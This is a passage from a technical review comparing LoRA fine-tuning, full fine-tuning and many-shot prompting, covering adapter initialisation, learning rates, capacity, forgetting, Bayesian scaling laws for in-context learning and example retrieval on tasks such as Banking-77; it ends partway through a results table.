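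Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so the adapter at first changes nothing. While B is zero, changing A doesn't affect the output, so the first step moves only B. Suppose the small example uses a rank-1 adapter with α/r = 1. If A starts as (1, 0), it passes on only the first number of the vector (1, 2), and the step that raised the probability to 0.62 in full fine-tuning raises it to 0.52. If A had length 1 and pointed along (1, 2), the result would be 0.62 again. If A were at right angles to (1, 2), B would receive zero and this message would not change it.

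A random A therefore misses most of what distinguishes the classes. Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026), in *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*, calculated that in BERT-base, whose vectors have 768 numbers, a random A of rank 8 captures about 1% of the differences between the classes' average vectors. Training corrects this slowly. In their runs, the overall size of A stayed within 5% of its starting value through the first phase. They instead set A to the directions in which the examples' vectors vary most, which captured up to 84% of these differences on the best-suited task. Their method, which also uses a different learning rate for B, beat ordinary LoRA in 29 of 30 tests with few examples, but the advantage shrank when they trained on the full datasets.

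### Which matrices to adapt, and how fast

Measurements favor adapting the feed-forward matrices, although Hu and colleagues originally recommended adapting only the attention matrices and many others followed them. Thinking Machines Lab compared two adapters on Llama 3.1 8B, one with 0.25 billion weights on the attention matrices and one with 0.24 billion on the feed-forward matrices. The feed-forward adapter learned clearly better, and adapting the attention matrices as well brought no further gain. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that feed-forward adapters also stored facts better in the same model, though some low-rank adapters limited to part of the model failed to train reliably. The simplest safe choice is to adapt every layer and both kinds of matrix.

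LoRA needs a higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab tuned 14 Llama and Qwen models and estimated that the rate should be about 10 times higher, but it has no adequate explanation for the difference. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested nine models from the same two families, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. The best learning rate was 0.001 for LoRA at every model size and about 0.00003 for full fine-tuning. That is a ratio of about 33, but the ratio is uncertain because the loss changes little near the best rate.

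A poorly chosen learning rate can make LoRA look worse than it is. On a task of classifying unsafe prompts, *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports 84.6% for full fine-tuning and 82.6% for LoRA, with learning rates fixed in advance. A search on separate data showed that LoRA scored 3.4 points lower at its fixed rate than at its best rate, while full fine-tuning scored only 0.2 points lower. The choice of learning rate could therefore account for most or all of the gap.

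The learning rate and number of epochs matter more when there are few examples, because how far the weights can move depends on the rate and the number of steps. O'Neill and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples, which gives 625 steps per epoch in batches of 8. Sixteen examples give two steps per epoch, so reaching 600 steps would take 300 epochs. With a low rate and few epochs, the model barely changes. With a high rate and many epochs, it may fit the 16 examples at the expense of everything else. LoRA also starts slowly because B has to grow from zero. For runs of under roughly 100 steps, Thinking Machines Lab suggests a rate about 15 times that of full fine-tuning. Finding the right settings also requires holding some examples out of training, which is hard to do with only 16.

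### Why the gains stop

More training examples or more passes over them can stop helping for several reasons. Comparing the model's results on the training examples and on new ones helps distinguish these reasons.

| Cause | On the training examples | On new examples | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little information in the examples | fits them completely | stays poor | more examples, and more varied ones |
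| Too little capacity in the adapter | cannot fit them all | stays poor | higher rank, more matrices |
| Too little training | has not fitted them yet | still improving | more steps, higher learning rate |
| Overfitting | loss keeps falling | loss starts to rise | fewer passes, fresh examples |

Sixteen of the bank's messages can cover at most 16 of its 77 categories. Raising the rank or training for more epochs doesn't add examples of the remaining categories, although the model may guess some of them from what it learned before. Overfitting means that the model keeps adapting to accidental features of the training examples, such as a spelling mistake that occurs only under "card arrival". It often happens when the examples contain too little information, because once the model has learned what they have in common, it can only learn their accidental features.

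### Sixteen examples and sixty-four

Bohnet, Dangovski and colleagues (2025) compared full fine-tuning, LoRA and prompting on small sets of examples in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Adaptation*. They tested Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, on 13 tasks and looked most closely at labelling each word in a sentence with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. Full fine-tuning reached competitive accuracy with as few as 16 examples. LoRA at rank 4 learned little from 16 examples but improved substantially with 64 or more.

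Bohnet and colleagues trained adapters of various ranks on 8 to 128 examples for 200 steps. Every adapter learned to label its own training examples perfectly, so capacity was not the problem. Accuracy on new sentences rose with both the rank and the number of examples, and with 128 examples it leveled off above rank 8. Higher-rank adapters also learned faster. Ranks 4 and 16 peaked at 82.5% and 83.3% by step 800, whereas rank 1 needed 3,000 steps to reach 83.4%. Full fine-tuning generalised from the same 16 examples, so they contained enough information for this model, but LoRA failed to extract it. Subedi and colleagues' result on random starting directions offers a likely reason, though they tested different models and tasks.

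On a harder task, finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, the examples provided too little information even for full fine-tuning. The model quickly fit its training examples perfectly, but its accuracy on new sentences was near zero with 16 examples and only about 20% with 1,024.

How much additional examples help depends heavily on the task. O'Neill and colleagues at Baseten, a company that trains models for customers, used four customer datasets, including one about leasing and one about security. For each example, a model drafted an answer and revised it until an automatic evaluator accepted it, so the answers contain few errors. Tripling the number of examples from 5,000 to 15,000, with a single pass over the data, lowered the loss on held-out examples by about 20% on leasing and 8% on security. The percentages were nearly the same for models with 4, 8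 and 14 billion weights.

The choice of examples also matters. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis of the LoRA Fine-Tuning Landscape*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) varied which examples they selected while keeping the number of examples and the mix of labels fixed. They grouped the examples by the direction each would push the adapted matrix. Drawing evenly from the groups gave better accuracy than drawing most examples from a few, especially at low ranks. Examples the model already answered confidently also helped less than uncertain ones. This is consistent with the error in the training step shrinking as the model becomes more confident.

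### How much an adapter can hold

Researchers measure an adapter's capacity in bits. Picking one of 77 labels takes at most 6.3 bits, so memorising the labels of all 10,003 bank messages takes at most about 63,000 bits.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how many bits an adapter can store by training adapters to memorise random tokens, which have no pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a list of 2,048, which is 11 bits per token and 704 per sequence. If the trained model's probabilities would let a program compress a sequence to 200 bits, the adapter has stored the other 504. On a small model with 2.2 million weights, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per weight. LoRA stored 3.40 bits per trained weight at rank 16 and 2.39 at rank 1. At equal size, adapters on the feed-forward networks stored 3.06 bits per trained weight and those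 on attention stored 2.03. Tan and colleagues suggest that a feed-forward adapter stores more because it directly changes the vector at the current position, whereas an attention adapter works through averages over earlier tokens.

At 2 bits per weight, a rank-16 adapter on a single 4,096 by 4,096 matrix could hold about 262,000 bits, four times what the bank's labels require. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on all the layers of a model with 7 billion weights could hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes. Long answers need more room, but one of O'Neill and colleagues' datasets, with about 15 million answer tokens, would still fit easily in that adapter at Thinking Machines Lab's rule of thumb of 1 bit per token.

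Ordinary fine-tuning seems to use little of this capacity. Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million weights on 2,000 addition problems, which raised accuracy on new problems from 77% to around 95%. Only about 193 bits of what the adapter stored were specific to the training problems.

Capacity does explain an older finding that LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* compared the two methods on programming and mathematics, using about 100,000 question-and-answer pairs in one setting and about 20 billion tokens of running text in another. Twenty billion tokens carry roughly 20 billion bits, 250 times the estimated capacity of a rank-16 adapter. According to Thinking Machines Lab, an adapter that is too small for its dataset keeps improving, but more slowly than full fine-tuning. On the small and medium datasets typical of fine-tuning, the lab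 found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning.

Back and colleagues found a sharp limit on how much an adapter can store. They trained adapters of rank 2 to 1,024 on 1,000 to 20,000 tokens of invented phone books and false statements such as "Paris is in Italy". At each rank, accuracy held up to a certain number of tokens and then dropped steeply. Higher-rank adapters could be trained on more tokens before the drop. Adapters of around rank 4 stored the most per trained weight.

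Limited storage alone probably doesn't explain this drop. Even if every token in the largest phone book were random, it would contain about 340,000 bits, while a rank-2 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B has about 6 million weights. Back and colleagues trained for 1,500 steps regardless of the amount of material, so a longer phone book gave each entry fewer repetitions, and too little training can look like too little capacity. Tan and colleagues showed how much repetition matters for arbitrary facts by hiding random eight-digit numbers, worth 26.4 bits each, among ordinary training examples and training for three epochs. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the dataset, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times.

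On practical tasks, raising the rank soon stops helping. O'Neill and colleagues found that rank 64 was enough for 5,000 examples, and that rank 128 improved the loss by less than 0.001 while doubling the adapter's size. *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a small Gemma model learning to use software tools scored highest at rank 32 and slightly lower at rank 64. Gains continue to higher ranks when the adapter covers very little of the model. When Zhang and colleagues adapted a single matrix in a language model, its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 61.7% at rank 4 to 66.3% at rank 256.

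### Repeated passes

O'Neill and colleagues also measured the effect of repetition on practical tasks. They trained models on the same 5,000 examples for 1, 2, 4 or 8 epochs and tracked the validation loss, the average loss on examples held out of training. In every combination of model, task and training method, the loss reached its minimum within about two epochs and then rose. On the harder tasks, it was 40 to 120% higher by the eighth epoch.

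Training once on 10,000 examples instead of twice on 5,000 lowered the validation loss in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. With 10,000 or 15,000 examples, four passes were still worse than one or two. The best number of passes hardly depended on the number of examples.

O'Neill and colleagues scored the models' answers with the customers' own evaluations, and the scores held steady or rose through eight epochs even though the validation loss also rose. This can happen when a model becomes overconfident. Suppose that after two epochs a model sorts 8 of 10 new messages correctly, giving the right label a probability of 0.8 in those cases and 0.2 in the other two. Its average loss is 0.50. If after eight epochs the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.001, the average loss is 1.39, but the model still sorts the same 8 messages correctly. Stopping as soon as the validation loss rises can therefore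 end training too early for the task.

Loss and quality also gave different results when LoRA was compared with full fine-tuning. In all 72 comparisons on the same model, data and batch size, full fine-tuning had an equal or lower validation loss, but the differences were small. LoRA achieved a median 98% of the improvement while training 3 to 13% as many weights. On the evaluators' scores, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning, with a clear lead on leasing. However, the training answers had all passed those same evaluators, so the scores measure how well a model learned from its examples and are not an independent test of quality.

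LoRA and full fine-tuning may treat doubtful labels differently. Steele (2026), in *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning*, used sentence pairs each labelled by 100 people. On pairs where people disagreed, the loss rose during training with LoRA but fell with full fine-tuning, which eventually fitted even disputed labels. LoRA's behavior could help on a dataset with some questionable labels, like Banking-77. But Steele used a learning rate of 0.00002 for both methods, one-fiftieth of the best LoRA rate in O'Neill and colleagues' tests on larger models, so the LoRA runs may have learned too little.

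### What the model loses elsewhere

Because training changes weights that other tasks also use, a model can get worse at things its examples never mentioned. Severe cases are called catastrophic forgetting. In Bohnet and colleagues' experiments, full fine-tuning on part-of-speech labelling reduced accuracy on general-knowledge questions to zero within a few training steps. When given instructions for another task, the model labelled the words of the instructions instead of following them. A model trained with LoRA on 64 examples kept its general knowledge, as a prompted model does because its weights don't change. With more data and longer training, LoRA also caused forgetting. Accuracy on the general questions fell below 20% with 512 examples, and the model with the best labelling accuracy, trained on 8,192 examples for 6,000 steps, forgot substantially.

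O'Neill and colleagues found no such advantage for LoRA. They measured general instruction-following with IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check. The untuned models with 8 billion weights scored 0.78. After full fine-tuning on customer support, one of them scored 0.73 at two epochs and 0.34 at eight. LoRA lowered the scores by similar amounts. Scores fell steeply on tasks with many instructions and barely fell on tasks that extract information from text.

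Much of the disagreement probably comes from the learning rate. Bohnet and colleagues ran full fine-tuning at rates between 0.0001 and 0.001, while O'Neill and colleagues found the best rate to be about 0.00003. At 0.001, Bohnet and colleagues' model learned the task but forgot the rest. At 0.0001, it avoided the worst forgetting but did not learn the task from so few examples. They deliberately used standard settings without early stopping to watch forgetting develop, so their results are better evidence that untuned full fine-tuning can fail in these ways than that it must. A single test by O'Neill and colleagues also suggests that the rate matters. When they kept it constant for eight epochs instead of lowering it gradually, the model fitted its task about equally well but scored 0.15 on IFEval instead of 0.39.

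*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with different structures. Bohnet and colleagues, summarising that work, describe the changes from full fine-tuning as small and spread out, while LoRA adds a few strong new directions that can override what was there before. In their own measurements, full fine-tuning changed the weights more than ten times as much as LoRA did, and most of the change was in the attention weights with both methods.

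Fine-tuning on one task can also make a model worse at closely related tasks. O'Neill and colleagues scored each trained model on all four of their customer tasks. Compared with the untuned model, each trained model scored higher on its own task, by 0.32 to 0.66 for three of the four, but lower on each of the other three tasks, by 0.05 to 0.44. A bank that fine-tuned a model to sort its messages would therefore need to test it again before using it to write the replies.

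## How accuracy grows with the number of examples in the prompt

Accuracy usually rises steeply over the first few examples in a prompt and then levels off. Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

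| Task | Baseline | 4 examples | 16 examples | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting facts from websites (SWDE) | 74.2 | 92.9 | 95.1 | 96.4 |
| School science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 38.8 | 93.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 48.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 48.8 |
| English to German translation (WMT16) | 34.5 | 37.0 | 37.4 | 37.5 |

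On ARC-Challenge, four examples raised accuracy by 55 points, and the next 28 added nothing. Upasani and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly. Four questions could hardly have taught the model school science, so the examples probably helped mainly by showing it how to write its answer. On GPQA, most of the small early gain had disappeared by 32 examples.

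### Examples as evidence about the task

The Bayesian account of in-context learning explains this shape. It treats the prompt as evidence about which task the text contains. Before the first example, the model gives each possible task a prior, a starting probability that comes from its training. Each example then raises the probability of the tasks that would make such an example likely and lowers the rest. With one right task and one rival, Bayes' rule gives:

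```
odds after n examples  =  prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^n

probability of the right task  =  odds / (1 + odds)
```

Suppose the right task has a prior of 1%, a rival task has the other 99%, and every example is three times as likely under the right task as under the rival.

| Examples | Odds for the right task | Probability of the right task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 8.3% |
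| 4 | 0.82 | 45% |
| 6 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 8 | 66 | 98.5% |
| 12 | 5,368 | 99.98% |

The second four examples add 53 points, and the third four add only the remaining 1.5. The curve also starts slowly because the prior is so low. With a prior of 30%, the probability would be 56% after one example and 97% after four, a steep start like the one familiar tasks tend to show.

The prior has a fairly small effect on how many examples are needed. Each example multiplies the odds, so lowering the prior a hundredfold, from 1% to 1 in 10,000, only doubles the number of examples needed to reach even odds, from about 4 to about 8. The likelihood ratio matters more. If each example were only 1.1 times as likely under the right task as under the alternative, reaching even odds from a 1% prior would take about 48 examples. Accuracy should therefore rise slowly on tasks that are hard to tell apart.

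### The scaling law

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned this reasoning into a formula for the whole curve:

```
          ρ₊ × P₊^(Kn+1)  +  ρ₋ × P₋^(Kn+1)
p(n)  =  -----------------------------------
            ρ₊ × P₊^(Kn)  +  ρ₋ × P₋^(Kn)
```

Here p(n) is the probability that the model gives to a correct next example after n examples. The priors are ρ₊ for the right task and ρ₋ for the alternatives. The right task gives a typical example probability P₊, and the alternatives give it P₋. K, the learning efficiency, is how much evidence the model takes from each example. At K = 0.5, two examples provide as much evidence as one example at K = 1.

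In the same two-task case, with P₊ = 0.6, P₋ = 0.2 and K = 1, p(n) is 0.20 with no examples, 0.38 with four and 0.59 with eight. It levels off at P₊, and further examples cannot raise it above that, because P₊ depends on how well the model can do the task once the task is clear. Halving K would double the number of examples needed to reach the plateau but would not change its height.

Arora and colleagues first tested the law on artificial text. They trained small models with the GPT-2 architecture on symbols from five random generators, mixed in equal parts, and then prompted the models with short sequences from one generator at a time. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, in line with the training mixture. K rose with the length of the sequences, which makes sense because a longer example contains more evidence.

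Arora and colleagues also fitted the law to the first 5% of each curve and predicted the rest. Its average error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for a power law and 0.081 for a logistic curve. When fitted to the whole curve, all the formulas did about equally well. Non-Bayesian formulas also matched the curves of real language models, so they do not claim to prove that language models are Bayesian learners.

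The law's derivation also assumes that all the examples are identical. As long as P₊ is larger than P₋, p(n) can only rise, so the law cannot describe the drops in accuracy that some models show after a few examples or in very long prompts. Arora and colleagues left out the last tenth of each real model's context window because many models got worse there.

K may also not be constant. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) let the evidence grow in proportion to N^(1−α) instead of N, the number of examples. Their formula closely matched S-shaped curves from a Llama model with 8 billion weights. If α were 0.5 in the two-task case, the probability would reach 45% after 16 examples instead of 4, and 98.5% after 64 instead of 8.

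### Do current models weigh evidence this way?

*Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) directly tests six models on a task with a known ideal answer. The models saw lists of numbers scattered around a hidden average, with a standard deviation of 60, and had to predict the next number. Some prompts also described the average, for instance as drawn from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 30. This description gives as much information about the average as (60/30)² = 4 listed numbers. If the prompt then lists four numbers that average 560, the ideal guess is halfway between 510 and 560, at 535. If the description instead gives a standard deviation of 10, it is equivalent to 36 numbers, and the ideal guess is 515.

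When the description was worth 36 numbers, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 9B came within 0.3 of the ideal predictor's error of about 9.4 if they wrote out their reasoning before answering. Without reasoning, none of the models that Nguyen and colleagues could run this way got even a third of the value out of such a description. Bayesian weighing thus describes these models' answers better when they reason first than when they answer immediately. This is a problem for the Bayesian account, which began as an explanation of what happens in the single pass from prompt to answer.

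The experiment also shows that a precise and reliable description in the prompt replaces many examples, so examples added after it help little. An unreliable description replaces far fewer. When the prompt stated a 10% chance that the description was wrong, its ideal value fell from about 35 numbers to 5, nearly all of which came from using the numbers to check the description. GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 achieved this value with reasoning, but only about 1 without it.

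The error curve for estimating a quantity also has a different shape from the curve for choosing between two tasks. Without a description, the ideal error after n numbers is about 60/√n, which is 30 after four numbers, 15 after 16 and 7.5 after 64. Halving the error takes four times as many examples, and there is no sharp plateau. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits a model's error into the uncertainty that remains after the examples, which shrinks as the prompt grows, and the model's distance from the ideal predictor. A curve may level off at a high error because of that distance, even if the examples contain more information.

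### From ten examples to a thousand

Sorting the bank's messages is more like estimating many quantities than choosing between two tasks, because the boundaries of all 77 categories are partly unknown. Bertsch and colleagues made the fullest measurements on tasks of this kind, mainly with older models of about 7 billion weights, including three versions of Llama 2 with context windows of 4,000, 32,000 and 80,000 tokens. They used five datasets of short texts with 6 to 151 categories, took 250 test questions from each and averaged the results over 10 random orders of the examples.

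Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by up to 50.8 percentage points. The version of Llama 2 with the longest context window gained an average of 36.8 points over the five datasets. On nearly every dataset, accuracy kept rising as examples were added, up to the limit of the context window. Where it leveled off, it did not fall significantly. The table gives the best accuracy in percent, first with randomly chosen examples and then with examples retrieved for their similarity to each question.

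| Dataset | Categories | Random, 4,000 tokens | Random, 80,000 tokens | Retrieved, 4,000 tokens | Retrieved, 80,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 82.3 | 90.0 | 90.8 | 94.3 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 61.4 | 77.2 | 78.8 | 83.9 |
| NLU | 68 | 76.9 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 89.6 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 56.4 | 88.1 | 93.2 | 94.0 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 60.9 | 89.3 | 87.6 | 93.8 |

With random examples, the longer window helped most on Banking-77 and Clinic-150, the datasets with the most categories. This is partly because it takes at least about 845 random examples, on average, to include all 151 categories of Clinic-150. Accuracy can therefore keep rising steeply over hundreds of examples, even if the model needs only a few per category.

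Bertsch and colleagues also tested SAMSum, a dataset of chat summaries. Scores kept rising up to at least 250 examples, but only from 79.8 with the shortest window to between 81 and 82 with longer ones.

### Choosing similar examples

Retrieving examples similar to the question helps most when the prompt is short. On Banking-77, choosing the stored messages that shared the most distinctive words with the question beat choosing at random by 51.5 points when the prompt held one example, but by only 4.9 points when it held 1,500. A single random example comes from the right category about once in 77 tries, whereas the most similar message often does. A large random set will contain some similar messages anyway.

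If newer models behave like Llama 2, retrieving examples for each question is a better use of money on Banking-77 than caching a large random set. Llama 2 reached 93.2% with retrieved examples in a 4,000-token window, which holds about 150 examples, and 88.1% with random examples and 80,000 tokens. Bertsch and colleagues point out that a provider can cache a fixed random set, while retrieval produces a new prompt for each question. But even with OpenAI's tenfold discount on cached text for GPT-6 Astra, reading 1,500 cached examples costs as much as processing 150 new ones, about 4 cents per question at Banking-77's average length.

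Studies disagree on whether retrieving similar examples still beats random selection in very long prompts. In Bertsch and colleagues' classification tests, retrieval's lead shrank but did not disappear. Upasani and colleagues found that random selection overtook retrieval with Llama 3.1 8B on Banking-77. Choosing the most similar message from each category, 77 examples in all, gave 83.4% accuracy. Choosing 70 per category the same way, 5,390 in all, filled the model's 128,000-token window and gave only 67.4%. The same number of random examples gave 82.3%, about as good as the 77 similar ones. The researchers suggest that similar examples become redundant in large numbers while random ones stay varied.

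Upasani and colleagues say that accuracy with random examples plateaus at 50 to 70 per category, but their evidence is thin. Accuracy still rose from 80.8% at 50 per category to 82.3% at 70, the most that fit in the prompt, and reordering the examples alone changed accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

### What the extra examples do

Bertsch and colleagues propose that long prompts help because the model finds the few examples that resemble the question, rather than combining all the examples into a better general rule. If the model mostly looks up similar examples, it should not need to pass much information between them.

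To test this, the researchers divided the examples into blocks and let each example attend only to its own block, the two blocks before it and the first block in the prompt. The question could still attend to everything. On Banking-77, blocks of 50 examples were enough to reach 95% of the accuracy of unrestricted attention. Accuracy was near zero with fewer than 10 examples per block, but with at least 10, adding more blocks raised it sharply. So each example needs to attend to some others, perhaps to establish the format and the contrast between categories, but after that the number of examples matters more than the links between distant ones.

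Accuracy also depends on which examples are next to each other. When Bertsch and colleagues sorted the examples by category on Clinic-150, accuracy dropped by 25.7 points at 1,169 examples. A prompt of that size has about eight examples per category, so after sorting, nearly all of an example's nearest neighbors had the same label. Sorting made little difference in short prompts, where few categories appear more than once. Randomly reordering the examples, by contrast, changed less than half as many predictions at 1,000 examples as at 10.

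*On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (Zou, Khalifa and Wang, 2024) gives further support to the idea that models retrieve relevant examples from the prompt. Two models with about 70 billion weights each were given either a full set of examples from Banking-77 and Clinic-150 or only the 10% most similar to the question. Accuracy was nearly the same either way, especially with long prompts. Removing that 10% and keeping the rest lowered accuracy at every prompt length.

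This process resembles the way induction heads copy labels more than it resembles applying a single averaged function vector. It may also explain why accuracy on such tasks keeps rising over many examples. A larger random set is more likely to contain a close match for any given question, but each further improvement in the closest match takes more examples than the last.

### The same examples in training

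Bertsch and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on their datasets, replacing its usual output with one score per category. With few examples, prompting generally beat LoRA. On most datasets, LoRA never caught up with long prompts, even when it had more examples to train on. Full fine-tuning did best on most datasets, but only with far more examples than fit in the context window. On Clinic-150, neither fine-tuning method beat prompting with the same number of examples.

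The researchers note that training on 4,096 examples may still be preferable to prompting with 1,000 if each answer has to use little compute. Their LoRA results are less reliable than the rest of the comparison because LoRA depends heavily on its learning rate.

### Tasks that keep gaining and tasks that stop

Zou and colleagues tested 12 models on 21 tasks with prompts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. With more examples, classification improved steadily and summarisation improved by less and less. Translation and reasoning showed no clear trend. In mathematics, examples helped only strong models, and only when the examples included step-by-step solutions.

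To sort the tasks, the researchers measured accuracy after removing the 10% of examples most similar to the question, and again after removing the 10% least similar. They then divided the second accuracy by the first. A ratio near 1 means that similar examples are no more useful than others. Classification tasks had ratios well above 1, and nearly all the others were close to 1. The table shows average scores for two of the models on five tasks with high ratios and eleven with low ones.

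| Model | Tasks | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 72B | similar examples matter | 36.4 | 54.2 | 73.4 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | similarity matters little | 48.0 | 50.3 | 51.0 | 48.0 | 48.2 |
| GLM-4 9B | similar examples matter | 31.6 | 46.4 | 63.6 | 72.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4 9B | similarity matters little | 40.5 | 42.0 | 40.7 | 38.9 | 39.1 |

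The scaling law may explain the flat rows. A few mathematics problems are enough to show that the task is mathematics, and after that the model is limited by how well it can solve them, which is P₊. By contrast, a message about a lost card nearly contains the answer to the next message about a lost card. The study may exaggerate the flatness, because when a dataset ran out of examples, Zou and colleagues filled the prompt by repeating earlier ones, which add no new information.

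The number of possible answers has a similar effect within classification. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026) tested models on detecting illicit promotion, and most leveled off when they only had to say yes or no. When they had to name the type of promotion, accuracy was still rising at 128 examples, the largest number tested. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (Dikaios, Perikos and Hatzilygeroudis, 2026) tested small open models on whether one sentence follows from another, a task with two or three possible answers. A few representative examples did as well as larger sets or better. For translation into languages with little training text, *Beyond Many-Shot Translation* (2026) reports that gains leveled off at between 16,000 and 65,000 tokens of examples, in models that accept a million.

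Accuracy on reasoning tasks sometimes changes considerably as examples are added. In *AdapShot* (Ou, Guo and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5 7B solved 46% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with no examples, 31% with 8, 45% with 256 and 58% with 512. On a second mathematics dataset, its accuracy peaked at 256 examples and halved at 512. These irregular changes are weak evidence for any particular best number of examples. Part of the gain probably again comes from the examples showing the model the answer format. On QNLI, a task with two possible answers, the same model scored 20% without examples, far below what guessing would achieve, so many of its answers must have been in the wrong form.

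Some gains do not need human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Self-Generated Annotations*, Gu, Zou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini label messages itself, then used the answers it reported most confidence in as prompt examples. Accuracy on Banking-77 rose from 61.5% to 78.0%, although the researchers reported only the best of several prompt sizes. On certain tasks, the best size was 1,000 examples or more. The model's own labels add no information about where the bank draws the boundaries between categories, so the examples can only have helped the model make better use of what it could already do, as Min and colleagues' random labels did. Without the confidence filter, the method did worse than an ordinary prompt with 16 correct examples in 20 of 32 comparisons.

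### The dispute over long prompts

Li and colleagues, who introduced the benchmark LongICLBench in 2024, found classification tasks where longer prompts do not always help. Bertsch and colleagues respond that the models were already failing on these tasks with short prompts. On TacRED, which asks how two things named in a sentence are related, accuracy fell as the number of examples rose from 1 to 10. On Discovery, which asks for the word that links two sentences, accuracy was near zero at every prompt length. Banking-77 is the only dataset both groups used, and both found that accuracy on it rose with more examples.

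Bertsch and colleagues left tasks like TacRED and Discovery out of their analysis. This is sensible for studying how gains grow, but it means their steadily rising curves describe only tasks on which the models had at least some success. Someone with a new task does not know in advance whether the models will have any success on it.

Zou and colleagues object to a different part of LongICLBench, Li and colleagues' argument that classifying texts with thousands of examples requires a model to understand the whole prompt. Models do almost as well with a tenth of the examples, so Zou and colleagues conclude that these tasks mainly measure how well a model finds examples similar to the text it is classifying.

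### Stronger and newer models

More capable models often need fewer examples. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024, between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150. Accuracy rose, then leveled off early. Some of the rise came from the models learning which labels exist, because the researchers did not restrict them to valid answers. The share of invalid labels kept falling after accuracy leveled off. Each data point comes from a single run. Clinic-150 is also fairly easy for models this strong, so accuracy might rise for longer on a harder task with many categories.

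Measurements from 2026 on newer models cover far fewer examples:

- *QCalEval* (2026) tests models on classifying plots from quantum computing experiments. Between zero and five examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 44.4 to 84.7 and Gemma 4 31B from 49.2 to 81.5, while the Qwen3.5 models did best with one example.
- *AltRA-Test* (2026) examines models that judge the quality of other outputs, with up to 15 examples on five datasets. Only four results changed beyond five examples.
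- *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) had GPT-5 predict which of two research ideas would do better. At its highest reasoning setting, it was right 61.1% of the time without examples and 60.4% with three.
- *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) compares five models, and the best number of examples ranged from zero to eight.

The gains from examples depend on how much of the task is new to the model. Three examples of a hard forecasting problem give a model little information about which research ideas succeed, and GPT-5 may already have understood the question without them. Examples help more with the plots, since a model may never have seen such images labelled in this way.

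In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) looked inside models as their accuracy rose. For each example, they placed the names of fruits on a hidden grid, listed the fruits along a random path through it, and then showed which fruit lies two steps to the right of another. The model had to answer the same kind of question for a new grid. Three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion weights became more accurate on all five grid shapes as examples were added, and the gains gradually leveled off by 32 examples.

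The researchers then tried to read the layout of the new grid from the models' internal vectors, and could do so as well with no examples in the prompt as with 32. The vectors encoded the grid from the path alone, but without examples the models made little use of it in their answers. With more examples, the information about the grid moved to different directions in the vectors, and erasing it harmed the answers more. The shift became smaller with each increase in the number of examples, as the learning curve flattened.

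## Why a few more examples can lower accuracy

Accuracy sometimes falls after the first one, two or ten examples. The examples themselves usually cause these early falls, though in some experiments the scoring accounts for a good part of the change. Very long prompts also lower accuracy, but a few short examples fill only a tiny part of a modern context window, so prompt length doesn't explain most early falls.

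### Sorting news articles

*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, July 2026) tested five models on sorting articles from the AG News dataset into World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. The answers were scored with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four classes. Each class's F1 score combines the share of articles the model put in that class that belonged there with the share of the class's articles that the model found. A perfect score is 1.

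| Model | 0 examples | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
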